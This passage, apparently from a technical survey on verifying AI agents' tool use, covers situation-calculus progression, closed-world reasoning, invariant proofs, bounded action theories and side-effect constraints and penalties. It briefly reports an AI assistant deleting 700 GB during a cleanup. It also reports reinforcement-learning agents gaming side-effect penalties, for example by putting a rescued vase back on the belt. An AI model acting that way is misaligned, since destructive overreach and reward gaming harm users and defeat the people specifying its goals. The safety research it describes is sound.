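Here n is the size of the agent's present description, m is the size of the successor state axioms, and c is the number of individual facts that the action may change. Size means the number of atomic formulas, connectives and quantifiers. The O means the size is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The factor 2ᶜ comes from forgetting, since c facts have 2ᶜ combinations of truth values and each combination can need its own copy of the description. For erasing one archive copy, c = 1, so the update needs two copies of the description.

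For a fixed set of tools and fluents, c has a fixed upper bound, so Claßen and Liu call the growth linear, but the bound can be large. They give it as l × bᵃ, where l is the number of fluents with local effects, b is the number of arguments of the action, and a is the largest number of arguments of any fluent. With five fluents of two arguments each and a tool with three arguments, the bound is 5 × 3² = 45, and 2⁴⁵ is about 35 trillion. The agent's knowledge usually rules out most combinations. In Liu and Lakemeyer's example of moving a toy block, five facts may change, which gives 32 combinations, but only two are consistent with what the agent knows.

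Repeated updates are a more serious concern because each starts from the result of the last, so the factors multiply. After 30 actions that each change one fact, the bound has grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion. Simplifying the description along the way can prevent this, as in the archive example, where two copies of a sentence shrank to "true".

Liu and Lakemeyer also found a case where updates are efficient. The agent's description must consist of general rules and "or" sentences built from single facts and their negations, and the conditions in the successor state axioms must not contain quantifiers. To forget P, a program combines each sentence that contains P with each that contains ¬P and discards the originals. For example, P ∨ C and ¬P ∨ L combine into C ∨ L, the same result as before. If only a small part of the description mentions the changed fluent, the update takes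 time proportional to the size of the description.

Claßen and Liu's bound is O(2ᶜ (n + m)²) for normal actions and O(2ᶜ⁺ᵈ (n + m)) for acyclic ones, where d is the length of the longest chain of dependencies between fluents. The acyclic bound is linear rather than quadratic in n + m because the definition of acyclic actions excludes sentences that relate two sweepingly changed fluents.

The agent must also be able to answer questions from the updated description. Claßen and Liu considered two fragments of first-order logic in which a program can always determine whether a conclusion follows, although the worst-case time grows at least exponentially. One fragment allows at most two variables. The other allows "for every" but not "there exists", and its only function symbols are names of objects. They proved that if the description and the instantiated axioms belong to one of these fragments,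 then so does the progression through any action in the three classes.

This result was not guaranteed, because forgetting can turn a two-variable description into one that two variables can't express. For the second fragment, earlier work had shown that a progression always exists but may be infinitely long, as with the paired files. Claßen and Liu showed that it is finite for the three classes. Their results are mathematical so far, and they note a lack of implementations and benchmarks for agents that reason this way.

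An agent that uses several services could save work if it kept a separate description for each and updated only the one it acts on. Ponomaryov and Soutchanski studied when this is possible and found that, even in a simple theory, a single action can leave a description that can no longer be divided the same way. Fluents shared between the parts cause particular trouble, so the specifier should avoid them where possible.

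### Knowing every file in a directory

In the archive example, the agent knew which files it was uncertain about. On a real computer, it also doesn't know what else exists. Early planning programs avoided this problem with the closed-world assumption, which treats every fact missing from the description as false. The open-world assumption treats missing facts as unknown.

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built softbots, programs that carried out people's requests by running Unix commands and using internet services. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of a request to send some budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU). The softbot may have a record of one Mitchell there, but there could be others, so it runs the command `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which lists all of them. If there are several,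 it prompts the user to choose one. It also records that its list of Mitchells at CMU is complete.

That last record is an example of local closed-world information, or LCW. It permits the closed-world assumption for one topic only. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, describe how their softbot's planner used it. The planner had a database M of single facts, each marked true or false, and a second database of statements such as

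    LCW(in(f, /tex))

This means that for every file f that is actually in the directory /tex, M contains the fact that f is there. The command `ls -a /tex`, which lists everything in the directory, makes the statement true. If the list contains only paper.tex and proofs.tex, the agent can conclude that no other file, such as foo, is there. It couldn't have stored these conclusions one by one, since there are infinitely many possible file names.

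To look up a fact, the planner first checks M. If the fact is there, the planner returns its recorded value. If it isn't, the planner returns "false" when an LCW statement covers the fact and "unknown" otherwise.

Actions that only observe can create such knowledge but not destroy it. Actions that change the world can do either. The table shows what happens to two statements about /tex, one covering its files and the other covering the files together with their lengths:

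| Action | "I know every file" | "I know every file and its length" |
|---|---|---|
| List the files with their lengths | Becomes true | Becomes true |
| Delete every file in /tex | Becomes true | Becomes true |
| Compress a file in /tex | Unaffected | Lost |
| Move in a file of unknown length | Unaffected | Lost |
| Move a file out | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Deleting every file in a directory gives the agent complete knowledge of the directory, even if it knew nothing about it before. Compressing a file makes its length unknown, so the statement that the agent knows every file's length no longer holds. The agent can restore that statement by measuring the file again, or it can keep a narrower one that excludes the file. The planner derived most of these consequences from the ordinary descriptions of the actions, so the specifier didn't have to list them.

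Golden and colleagues used LCW to carry out requests about "all" files. To print everything in /papers, the softbot listed the directory, then planned and carried out the printing of each file it found. Listing first also makes wildcards easier to specify. Once the agent knows every file that `rm *.log` will match, it can replace the command with a finite series of deletions that name their files, and these have local effects on which files exist. *Two Approaches to Efficient Open-World Reasoning*, by De Giacomo and Levesque, similarly shows that an agent that observes the right things at the right time can use a simple procedure that would otherwise be correct only in a closed world.

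### What the softbots gained

The softbot also used LCW to avoid gathering information it already had. In a typical file search, it ran 16 unnecessary `ls` commands without LCW and none with it, because LCW let it recognize when another command would reveal nothing new.

Golden and colleagues compared the softbot with and without LCW on two sets of tasks that involved finding and moving files. In the first set, 13 of the 22 tasks were solvable, and the softbot executed 55 steps with LCW and 724 without it. In the second set, all 14 tasks were solvable, and it executed 55 steps with LCW and 140 without it. The gain was probably larger in the first set because LCW lets the softbot recognize when it has seen everything, so it can give up on an impossible task instead of continuing to look. These figures understate the savings, because without LCW the softbot ran out of time on eight tasks in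 the first set and one in the second.

Etzioni (1997) reports in *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* that the technique reduced the number of actions the softbot executed by a factor of one hundred, an even larger effect. An inference took about 2 milliseconds and an update about 1.2. The method was sound, meaning that it drew only conclusions its information supported, but it was incomplete, so it missed some of them. In the experiments it made over 99% of the desired inferences. That figure depends on the queries a softbot makes, and is weaker evidence of how the method would perform on tasks that need more complicated reasoning.

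The softbot's method was fast partly because its database M held only single facts. M couldn't record "paper.tex or the cache has an archive copy", so the softbot would have treated both facts as unknown, which is safe but loses information. In *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas present a later method that is tractable, sound and complete, and covers everything the softbot's method did. Babaian and Schmolze (2006), in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning*, use a different representation to achieve the same three properties in environments where the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

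### When "every file" is wrong

An LCW statement is only as reliable as the observation that created it. Plain `ls` omits files whose names begin with a dot, and many online services return only the first page of results or only the items the user has permission to see. The specification of a listing tool therefore has to define the set of items that the list covers completely. A mistake here is worse than one missing fact because the agent will treat everything missing from the list as nonexistent.

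The planner also assumed that nobody else changed the environment without its knowledge. If a colleague saves a file in /tex after the agent lists the directory, the agent will wrongly conclude that the file isn't there. The softbot reduced this risk by setting expiration times on its beliefs, including LCW statements, and by recovering from errors. Expiration times help if changes are rare, but they don't guarantee that a belief is still true when the agent acts on it.

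None of this helps with a kind of fact that the state leaves out, as the first model of the disk left out hard links. Suppose a colleague's web page links to proofs.tex, but the state has no fluent for such links. The agent breaks the link if it renames the file. The description has no fact about web links to mark as unknown, and forgetting removes outdated knowledge only about fluents that somebody has named.

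## Proving properties of action sequences when states cannot be listed

An effect specification describes one action, but an agent's user cares about the whole sequence of actions, called a run. If the agent follows a fixed plan, we can check it by working backwards from the goal. If the agent chooses its actions as it goes, we need a property that stays true after every action it might choose.

### Working backwards through a plan

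Suppose the agent plans to archive paper.tex and then delete it. Let `archived` be the set of files whose latest version has a copy in the archive. The goal, R, is

    used < 90 ∧ paper.tex ∈ archived

If each file has one name and no other program is using it, the two actions are:

    archive(f):  requires f ∈ files;   archived := archived ∪ {f}
    delete(f):   requires f ∈ files;   files, used := files − {f}, used − size(f)

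To find the weakest precondition of the plan, we apply the substitution rule twice, starting with the last action:

    wp(archive; delete, R)  =  wp(archive, wp(delete, R))

Deletion doesn't change `archived`, so the condition that must hold between the two actions is

    paper.tex ∈ files ∧ used − size(paper.tex) < 90 ∧ paper.tex ∈ archived

Going back through the first action replaces `archived` with archived ∪ {paper.tex}. The last part is then true in every state, which leaves

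    paper.tex ∈ files ∧ used − size(paper.tex) < 90

With 94 GB in use and a 5 GB paper, this is true. It no longer requires a copy to exist, because the first action, archiving, makes one. In the reverse order, archiving comes last and requires paper.tex to exist at that point. Working backward through the deletion turns this requirement into paper.tex ∈ files − {paper.tex}, which is false in every state, so the reversed plan never works.

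The calculation also shows a weakness in the original plan. If archiving can fail and leave everything unchanged, the weakest precondition must cover that outcome too, so it again includes the requirement paper.tex ∈ archived. The agent should therefore delete the paper only after the archive tool replies "ok". This revised plan never destroys the only copy, but it no longer guarantees that usage falls below 90 GB.

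In the situation calculus, regression replaces each fluent in a formula with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom until the formula mentions only the initial situation (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015, *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*).

### A property that survives every action

A language-model agent usually has no fixed plan. But we can treat it as a program that repeatedly picks any of its tools, with any arguments. In the notation that Leivant uses, where ∪ means "either" and * means "any number of times", an agent with four tools is

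    (archive ∪ edit ∪ create ∪ delete)*

Hoare's logic has a rule for each symbol. If {I} a {I} is true for every action a, it is also true for the choice between those actions. If {I} α {I} is true, so is {I} α* {I}. If I also holds at the start, it is an invariant. The proof takes one check per tool and covers runs of any length, however the language model chooses its calls.

The rule that the agent never deletes a file that has no backup concerns the past, so we use a history variable, `lost`, to hold every file that had no archive copy when the agent deleted it. The rule is then lost = ∅. If delete(f) requires f ∈ archived, the proof is immediate, because only a deletion can change `lost`, and the precondition prevents the agent from deleting a file that has no archive copy.

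Now suppose that querying the archive is slow, so the delete tool consults a local list, `marked`, instead:

| Action | Requires | Effect on `archived` | Effect on `marked` |
|---|---|---|---|
| archive(f) | f exists | Adds f | Adds f |
| edit(f) | f exists | Removes f | Removes f |
| create(f) | f doesn't exist | Removes f | Removes f |
| delete(f) | f exists and is in `marked` | None | None |

(Creating a file removes its name from both sets because any copy in the archive belongs to an earlier file of that name.)

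If all three sets start empty, no run ever breaks the rule. Yet the check fails for deletion, because it includes a state where nothing has been lost and paper.tex exists and is in `marked` but not in `archived`. In that state, the tool would allow the deletion, and the paper would be lost. No run reaches this state, but the condition lost = ∅ doesn't exclude it.

The remedy is to prove something stronger:

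    lost = ∅ ∧ marked ⊆ archived

The first three actions treat the two sets alike, so they preserve the new part. Deletion also preserves it because it changes neither set. Since f is in `marked`, it is also in `archived`, so deleting it loses nothing. All four checks now succeed.

We could have found the missing condition by working backwards from lost = ∅ through deletion, which gives "every existing file in `marked` is in `archived`". Programs can do some of this work. Kelly and Pearce (2007), in *Property Persistence in the Situation Calculus*, give an algorithm that reduces the question of whether a property will hold in all future situations to one that doesn't mention future situations. Bertossi, Pinto and colleagues, in *Automating Proofs of Integrity Constraints in Situation Calculus*, used a theorem prover for induction to show that conditions hold in every state a database can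 reach.

Working backwards doesn't always end. Suppose an account starts at €10 and each payment takes €2. To prove that the balance is never exactly €1, we would also have to prove that it is never €3, never €5, and so on forever. To avoid this, someone has to notice that the balance is always even, which proves the claim immediately.

A failed check can also reveal a real mistake. Suppose create(f) removes f from `archived` but not from `marked`. The agent could then archive a file called draft, delete it, create a new file called draft, and delete the new file without a backup. The proof would also fail if the storage provider erased copies after a year, because erasure would be a fifth action that doesn't preserve marked ⊆ archived.

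### Why no program can always find the answer

No program can either prove the rule or find a run that breaks it for every specification, because a few simple tools can carry out any computation.

One proof uses an Abacus machine, which has a fixed number of counters, each holding a whole number, and a numbered list of instructions. The machine halts when it reaches the last instruction. No program can determine, for every such machine, whether it halts.

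A file service can imitate this machine. The number of files in directory A is the first counter, the number in directory B is the second, and a fluent called `step` holds the number of the current instruction. If instruction 3 is "add 1 to the first counter and go to instruction 5", the matching action is

    requires:  step = 3
    effect:    a new file exists in A;   step := 5

An action subtracts 1 by deleting a file and tests for zero by checking whether the directory is empty. We add another action that deletes paper.tex and requires `step` to be the last instruction. The paper is then safe exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that could always determine whether the paper is safe could also solve the halting problem. *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014) uses Abacus machines in a similar way to prove that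 no program can always determine whether a plan exists when web services can output new objects.

Corrêa, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with Object Creation*, use a Turing machine instead. The cells of its tape are objects, and an action creates a new cell whenever the machine moves past the right-hand end. They also show that a search that tries all plans of one step, then all of two steps, and so on, will eventually find a plan if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't.

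*Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* doesn't regard this as a critical problem in practice, since most planning tools have the same limitation. That is reasonable when the user wants the plan. In a safety check, however, the "plan" is a way to do harm. The user hopes to learn that none exists, but if none does, the search may never stop.

*Delete-Free Planning with Object Creation is Undecidable* (Corrêa, 2025) shows that planning remains undecidable even when actions can create objects and add facts but never remove any. Leivant notes that some true triples also have no proof in Hoare's logic, because a program can list all the provable triples but no program can list all those that are true in every interpretation.

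### Infinitely many objects, but few at a time

These results rule out a method that works for every specification. They leave room for methods that work for a restricted class, and De Giacomo and colleagues identified a useful one, bounded action theories. There may be infinitely many objects, but in every state that the agent can reach, each fluent is true of fewer than b objects, or combinations of objects, for some fixed number b:

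    |{x : F(x, s)}| < b     for every fluent F and every reachable situation s

Consider a help desk whose queue holds at most 20 open tickets:

    submit(t):  requires that t is not open and fewer than 20 tickets are open;
                makes open(t) true
    answer(t):  requires open(t);  makes answered(t) true
    close(t):   requires answered(t);  makes open(t) and answered(t) false

The desk may handle any number of tickets over the years, but each fluent is true of at most 20 tickets at a time, so b = 21 is enough.

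The queue has infinitely many states, because the open tickets could have any numbers. To see how they merge, take a smaller queue with room for two. In one state, ticket 17 is unanswered and ticket 18 is answered. In another, ticket 731 is unanswered and ticket 506 is answered. The tools treat all tickets alike, so whatever the agent can do to ticket 17 in the first state, it can do to ticket 731 in the second. If we ignore the numbers, only six states remain:

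| Number of open tickets | Possible states |
|---|---|
| 0 | Empty |
| 1 | Unanswered; answered |
| 2 | Both unanswered; one of each; both answered |

For the queue of 20, the same count gives 231 states.

Some properties follow a particular ticket from one state to the next, so the numbers can't be ignored. De Giacomo and colleagues build the finite model with a limited stock of reusable names. Starting from the initial state, their procedure tries every action on the objects in the current state and on a few names not in use there. It computes the next state from the successor state axioms. If the next state matches one already in the model after a renaming that keeps the names of the current state's objects, the procedure adds an arrow to the existing state instead of creating a new one. The name of a closed ticket can later stand for a new ticket. If a state contains at most m objects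 and an action has at most N arguments, 2m + N names are enough. For the full queue, m is 20 and N is 1, so 41 names are enough for infinitely many tickets.

A finite stock of names allows only finitely many states, so the procedure stops and an ordinary model checker can examine the result. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the finite model satisfies the same formulas as the infinite one in a version of the μ-calculus, a logic that can express that something is always true, will eventually be true, or can be made true. For the help desk, a program could verify that nobody ever closes an unanswered ticket and that every open ticket can eventually be closed.

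The problem is thus decidable for bounded theories, even if the agent has incomplete knowledge of the initial state. If that knowledge is complete and the number of arguments per fluent has a fixed limit, the problem is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can then solve it in time exponential in b, but every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case.

The result also requires the theory to have finitely many kinds of action. The logic can follow an object from state to state only while some fluent is true of it, so it can't express "a closed ticket can be opened again", because a returning ticket counts as a new one in the model. In some cases, the specifier can get around this by adding a fluent that stores one ticket for later reference.

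Objects also have no built-in order or arithmetic. If the desk must answer the oldest ticket first, the specification needs a fluent such as before(t, u), which is true of at most 190 pairs for 20 tickets. Used disk space is a single number, but it is harder to handle because updating it requires addition, and a few numbers with addition, subtraction and a test for zero are enough to build an Abacus machine. *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Processes Modulo Theories via Covers and Automata* (2023) covers a class of processes with arithmetic for which verification is decidable. In this class, current values must depend on a bounded number of past steps, which excludes a running total because it depends on every earlier payment.

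### A log that only grows

Suppose the help desk also keeps a log, and every action adds an entry to it. After b actions the log has b entries, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bound, even though the queue is bounded. The backup example is also unbounded, because `archived` can keep growing. The invariant proof worked there because it didn't require counting the files.

De Giacomo and colleagues describe several ways to obtain a bound, each with a cost for the log:

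- **Block actions that would exceed it.** Regression supplies the extra precondition. For a device that stores fewer than b photos, taking a photo requires that fewer than b − 1 be stored already. A full log, however, would stop the agent altogether.
- **Replace old facts with new ones**, as in a menu with a fixed number of favorite websites. The log would then keep only recent entries.
- **Let facts expire** after a fixed number of actions unless something refreshes them. This suits a record of which servers are online, but not an audit log.

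It is often best to leave the log out of the state and keep only what the rule depends on. Any bound the proof assumes must also hold in the real service. If the help desk accepts a 21st ticket, a proof for a queue of 20 no longer applies.

If the initial state is within a given bound b, a program can determine whether the theory always stays within b. But *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) proves that whether any bound exists is undecidable for systems whose actions call outside services and store the new data they return, much as an agent's tools do. One can test b = 1, b = 2 and so on, but if no bound exists, the testing never ends.

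### Other methods and what they miss

Three other methods don't need a bound on the number of facts. They differ in what a successful check guarantees:

| Method | What success guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | No violation within k actions | Misses violations that take longer |
| Abstract interpretation | No violation in any run | Raises false alarms |
| Interactive proof | No violation in any run | Somebody has to find the proof |

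Bounded model checking writes out k steps as one formula and gives it to a solver:

    Init(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Here R is the transition relation for all the actions together. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, they describe a run that breaks the rule, which a person can replay. MANTRA's solver checks runs of limited length in this way. With the faulty create tool, which leaves a new file in `marked`, the shortest harmful run has four steps (archive, delete, create, delete), so a check with k = 3 misses the mistake and a check with k = 4 finds it. The method is good at finding errors, but a check limited to 16 calls does not rule out an error at the 17th.

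Abstract interpretation covers runs of any length by replacing exact states with rough descriptions. Suppose a disk has 80 GB in use, and a program adds a 2 GB file whenever usage is below 90 GB. The analysis can describe usage by an interval of whole numbers. It starts with 80 to 80, applies the action to get 80 to 82, and continues until the interval stops growing, at 80 to 91. This proves that usage never reaches 92 GB. Usage actually never exceeds 90 GB, because it is always even, but the interval also includes odd numbers, so the analysis raises a false alarm about 91 GB. An analysis that described `marked` and `archived` separately would raise a similar false alarm, because its descriptions would omit that one contains the other.

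With a suitable choice of descriptions, the analysis always stops and never misses a violation that the specification allows, but it may also report violations that the specification rules out. By contrast, merging states that differ only in their names preserves every property that the logic of De Giacomo and colleagues can express.

In an interactive proof, a person supplies the invariant and the main steps, and a program called a proof assistant checks them. This method can handle arithmetic, growing logs and unlimited numbers of files together. But if nobody finds a proof, we don't know whether the property is false or nobody has found the right invariant yet. A bounded check is therefore worth running first, since a short counterexample can save days of trying to prove something false.

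### Combining proofs about different kinds of program

An agent that controls a machine needs a proof about both software and physics, and tools for one seldom handle the other. Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic*, show how to combine them, using a car that approaches a stop sign. A Java program chooses the acceleration a, and the car then moves for at most time T before the program runs again:

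    env:   t := 0;  (x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T)

In this formula, a prime means a rate of change, so the position x changes at the rate v, and the speed v changes at the rate a. The proof tool KeY can verify Java programs but not differential equations. KeYmaera X can verify these equations, but it cannot handle Java's objects in memory or its integers, which overflow when they become too large.

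Both tools use a form of dynamic logic, in which programs appear inside formulas. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that it is true after some run. A Hoare triple {P} α {Q} becomes P → [α]Q. Dynamic logic can also express properties that a single triple can't, such as

    [agent] ⟨restore⟩ (paper.tex ∈ files)

which means that, whatever the agent does, the user can still get the paper back.

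Teuber and colleagues treat each program logic as a module. An operation they call lifting adds constructs such as choice and loops to a module, along with sound proof rules for them. Another, combination, merges two modules so that a single program can mix both languages. The car becomes a loop in which the Java program, `ctrl`, alternates with the physics. If we leave out the steps that pass values between the two, a proof can have this outline:

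    Safe → [ctrl] Mid
    Mid  → [env] Safe
    therefore   Safe → [(ctrl; env)*] Safe

Safe could mean that the car can still stop before the sign, and Mid that it will still be able to do so after driving for time T with the chosen acceleration. The first line is a claim about Java and the second is a claim about differential equations, so the existing tool for each can prove it. The last line follows from the rules for sequences and loops, as in the backup proof.

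Separate contracts for the two components could support a similar argument, but Teuber and colleagues point out that no program logic would cover the step joining them. Contracts also usually allow more behavior than a component really has, which is safe for claims about every run but not for claims that some run succeeds. The combined logic handles both kinds of claim. Teuber and colleagues proved its rules sound in the proof assistant Isabelle and used it to verify the car. They also proved that, under the usual assumptions, reasoning about the combination is no harder than reasoning about its parts and the data they share. Reasoning about the parts can still be hard, since each has the limits described above.

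The case study doesn't include a language model, but lifting can also add an instruction called havoc, which gives a variable an arbitrary value. Someone writing a specification could use havoc to represent the model's choice of a tool's arguments. A proof would then cover every choice, so it would succeed only if the rest of the program blocked the harmful calls.

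## Saying which changes are acceptable

A proof that an agent never breaks a rule is useful only if the rule is the right one. In the full-disk example, adding paper.tex to the goal protects one file, but a real computer holds thousands, and nobody can list every unwelcome change. Habbe (2026), in *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn*, reports a cleanup that went wrong. A developer wanted an AI assistant to clear junk that was taking up disk space, and it deleted 700 GB.

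### Conditions to leave alone and conditions to put back

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), the source of the disk task, proposed two kinds of limit that a user can state once and apply to every request. Each takes a condition C with variables, such as exists(f) ∨ archived(f). Cθ is C with its variables replaced by particular objects. W₀ describes the state in which the user gives the command, Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action, and Wₙ the state at the end. G is the goal, and ⊨ means "implies".

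    dont-disturb(C):   if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ                  for every θ and every j from 1 to n
    restore(C):        if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ      for every θ

Under a dont-disturb constraint, no action may make the condition C false for anything it was true of at the start. A restore constraint lets the agent make C false along the way, as long as C is true again at the end. The restore constraint does not apply if the goal itself requires C to be false.

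A dont-disturb constraint takes strict priority over the user's goal, and the goal takes strict priority over a restore constraint. Under dont-disturb(exists(f) ∨ archived(f)), an agent must refuse a request to free space if it can do so only by destroying unarchived files. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent whose task requires leaving a file uncompressed still carries out the task.

Suppose a user wants all files to be private, but one is already public. The ordinary rule "every file is private at all times" is broken before the agent does anything. The constraint dont-disturb(private(f)) compares each file with its starting state, so it only forbids the agent from making more files public.

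Ordinary rules can also contradict one another, as when one requires every file to be private and another requires the home page to be public. No program can always determine whether a set of such rules is consistent. Dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, because each protects only what is true in the starting state, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. However, they may still rule out every plan that reaches the goal.

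Preventing all change to P takes two constraints, dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)), which are consistent even though they look contradictory. Weld and Etzioni mistakenly give dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) as an example of a constraint that forbids any change to P. By their definition it forbids nothing, because P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is not true of anything at the start.

### Four responses to a threat

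Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes when the effect would break it. Deleting paper.tex makes exists(paper.tex) false, which breaks exists(f) ∨ archived(f) if the archive has no copy. The planner then has four possible responses:

| Response | When it is available | Example on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow the threat | The effect was already true at the start | Delete a temporary file that the agent itself created |
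| Confront it | The effect is conditional, and the agent can make its condition false | Move paper.tex out of `work` before clearing `work` |
| Evade it | The agent can make another part of the constraint true | Archive paper.tex before deleting it |
| Refuse the action | Always | Look for another way to free space |

If a plan deletes paper.tex directly, the planner can't disavow the threat, because the paper existed at the start, or confront it, because the deletion is unconditional. It must either evade the threat by archiving the paper first or give up on deleting it. To find that archiving step, it works backwards through the deletion, as when computing a weakest precondition, and adds archived(paper.tex) as a subgoal.

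The constraint also applies to the cache, so the agent would have to archive 6 GB of data that it could have deleted. The specifier can prevent this by protecting exists(f) ∨ archived(f) ∨ replaceable(f) instead, but somebody then has to record which files are replaceable.

The first response, as Weld and Etzioni word it, can let the planner delete the last copy of a file. Suppose a file f is in the archive but not on the disk. The agent copies it to the disk, erases the archive copy, and then deletes the disk copy. The erasure is safe because a copy is still on the disk. The deletion makes exists(f) false, but exists(f) was also false at the start, so the planner disavows the threat. The planner should instead check whether the whole condition, exists(f) ∨ archived(f), was false at the start.

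The planner can check an action against a constraint without listing the states, in time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint. It is harder to predict how refusing actions changes the search as a whole. It leaves fewer plans to consider, but the planner may have to look further for a safe one, and may never stop if there is none.

The planner deals with restore constraints last. It finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds a cleanup goal for each condition that the plan has changed. To search old mail, for example, it uncompresses the files, searches them and compresses them again. It drops any cleanup goal it can't achieve. The plan can therefore leave more conditions unrestored than necessary, because the planner doesn't go back and choose a different action for the main goal. Weld and Etzioni didn't encounter this problem in the cases they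 investigated, and they point out that most actions on a computer have an inverse.

### What the two constraints assume

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that only the agent changes the world, and that each action is indivisible and has a predictable result. Each action's description must also list every fact that the action changes, directly or indirectly. If the description of deleting libpng doesn't list the programs that stop working, dont-disturb(works(p)) won't prevent the deletion.

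The definition of dont-disturb protects only what W₀ implies, so it can allow an agent with incomplete information to change things it doesn't know about. If the agent has never listed a directory, for example, W₀ doesn't imply that proofs.tex is in it, so the agent may clear the directory without breaking the constraint. In an open world, the specifier needs a stricter version, which requires that for every starting state the agent's knowledge allows, whatever was true of C in that state stays true.

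Under the second assumption, nothing else changes the world, so the starting state is also the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing. Once other people and programs act too, these are different baselines, and the specification has to use one or the other. The choice matters because the two baselines can require the agent to do opposite things.

### Changed compared with what?

Suppose a colleague deletes old.log while the agent is working, and the agent is subject to restore(exists(f)). Because the file existed at the start, the agent has to put it back, undoing the colleague's decision. If the comparison were instead with what would have happened without the agent, the file would not count as missing, because the colleague would have deleted it anyway.

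The second baseline fails in a different case. A nightly job is about to delete a draft, and the user asks the agent to rescue it. The agent moves the draft to a safe place. Without the agent, the draft would be gone by morning, so its survival now counts as a change, and the agent can reduce the change by deleting the draft. A third baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only:

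| Baseline | A colleague deletes a file | The agent has rescued a file |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent puts it back | The agent keeps it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent leaves it deleted | The agent deletes it |
| The state if the agent had skipped this one action | The agent leaves it deleted | The agent keeps it |

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues observed both failures in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer while the agent crosses the room. With two of the three penalties they tried, an agent judged against the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In another, the agent earned a reward for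 taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Under several penalties that used the never-acted baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The step-by-step baseline produced neither behavior.

That baseline has weaknesses too. A vase placed on a conveyor belt breaks only later, so the comparison has to follow both futures for a while. Krakovna and colleagues also describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that the baseline may discourage an agent from acting exactly when safety requires it, and calls the choice of baseline an unsolved problem. This baseline is still used, for instance in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025).

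### Impact measures and what followed

The 2018 experiments belong to a line of work on impact measures, which flourished until about 2020. The idea was to subtract from the agent's reward a penalty for the distance d between the present state s and the baseline state b. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, relative reachability, is

    d(s; b)  =  (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

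Here S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability. Destroying the only copy of a paper makes every state that contains the paper unreachable, while deleting a cache that a program can rebuild makes few or no states unreachable. The penalty can therefore be higher for destroying the paper than for deleting the cache, even if nobody has specified that the paper should be protected.

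The sum runs over all states. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states in their small worlds, but acknowledged that the exact measure is intractable in anything more complex. A related measure, attainable utility preservation, uses a chosen set of other goals instead of states and penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue them. This still requires computing the best achievable result for each goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces those calculations with scores from overseers, such as smaller language models.

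Penalties also have to be the right size. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that a heavy penalty can make doing nothing the best choice. In a chaotic environment, where any action alters much of what follows, a penalty light enough to let the agent act may be too light to prevent harm.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, brought the subject back to STRIPS. They define a side effect as any change that the goal didn't prescribe. The simplest method is to choose the plan that changes the fewest fluents, but on the disk this gives bad advice: archiving the paper and then deleting it changes one more fluent than deleting it outright. Their better method counts the goals that other agents can no longer achieve. In one example, a robot truck contaminates the ground it crosses and blocks a beaver and a raccoon:

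| How the planner chose | Unprescribed changes | Animals' goals blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without regard to side effects | 17 | 3 |
| Fewest changes | 13 | 3 |
| Fewest blocked goals | Not reported | 1 |

The specifier now has to list goals worth preserving, which is more feasible than listing all harmful changes. Planning with any of these methods took at least ten times as long as usual, and irrelevant objects made it slower still. Tripling the number of objects in one storage problem raised the time to find the plan with the fewest changes from 7 to 164 seconds. The method also overlooks any damage that no fluent describes.

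### Comparing an action with a null action

For language-model agents, researchers have mostly studied side effects when testing an agent or when deciding whether to let a call through, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes. Both require a definition that applies to a single call. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives one in order to price the risk of each action, as an insurer would. A contract designates certain external parts of the state, such as financial ledgers, databases and messages to other people. An action a is side-effect-bearing if, for at least one designated part e,

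    P(e′ | s, a)  ≠  P(e′ | s, null action)

and the agent can't freely and immediately undo the change by itself, within limits of time and cost set in the contract.

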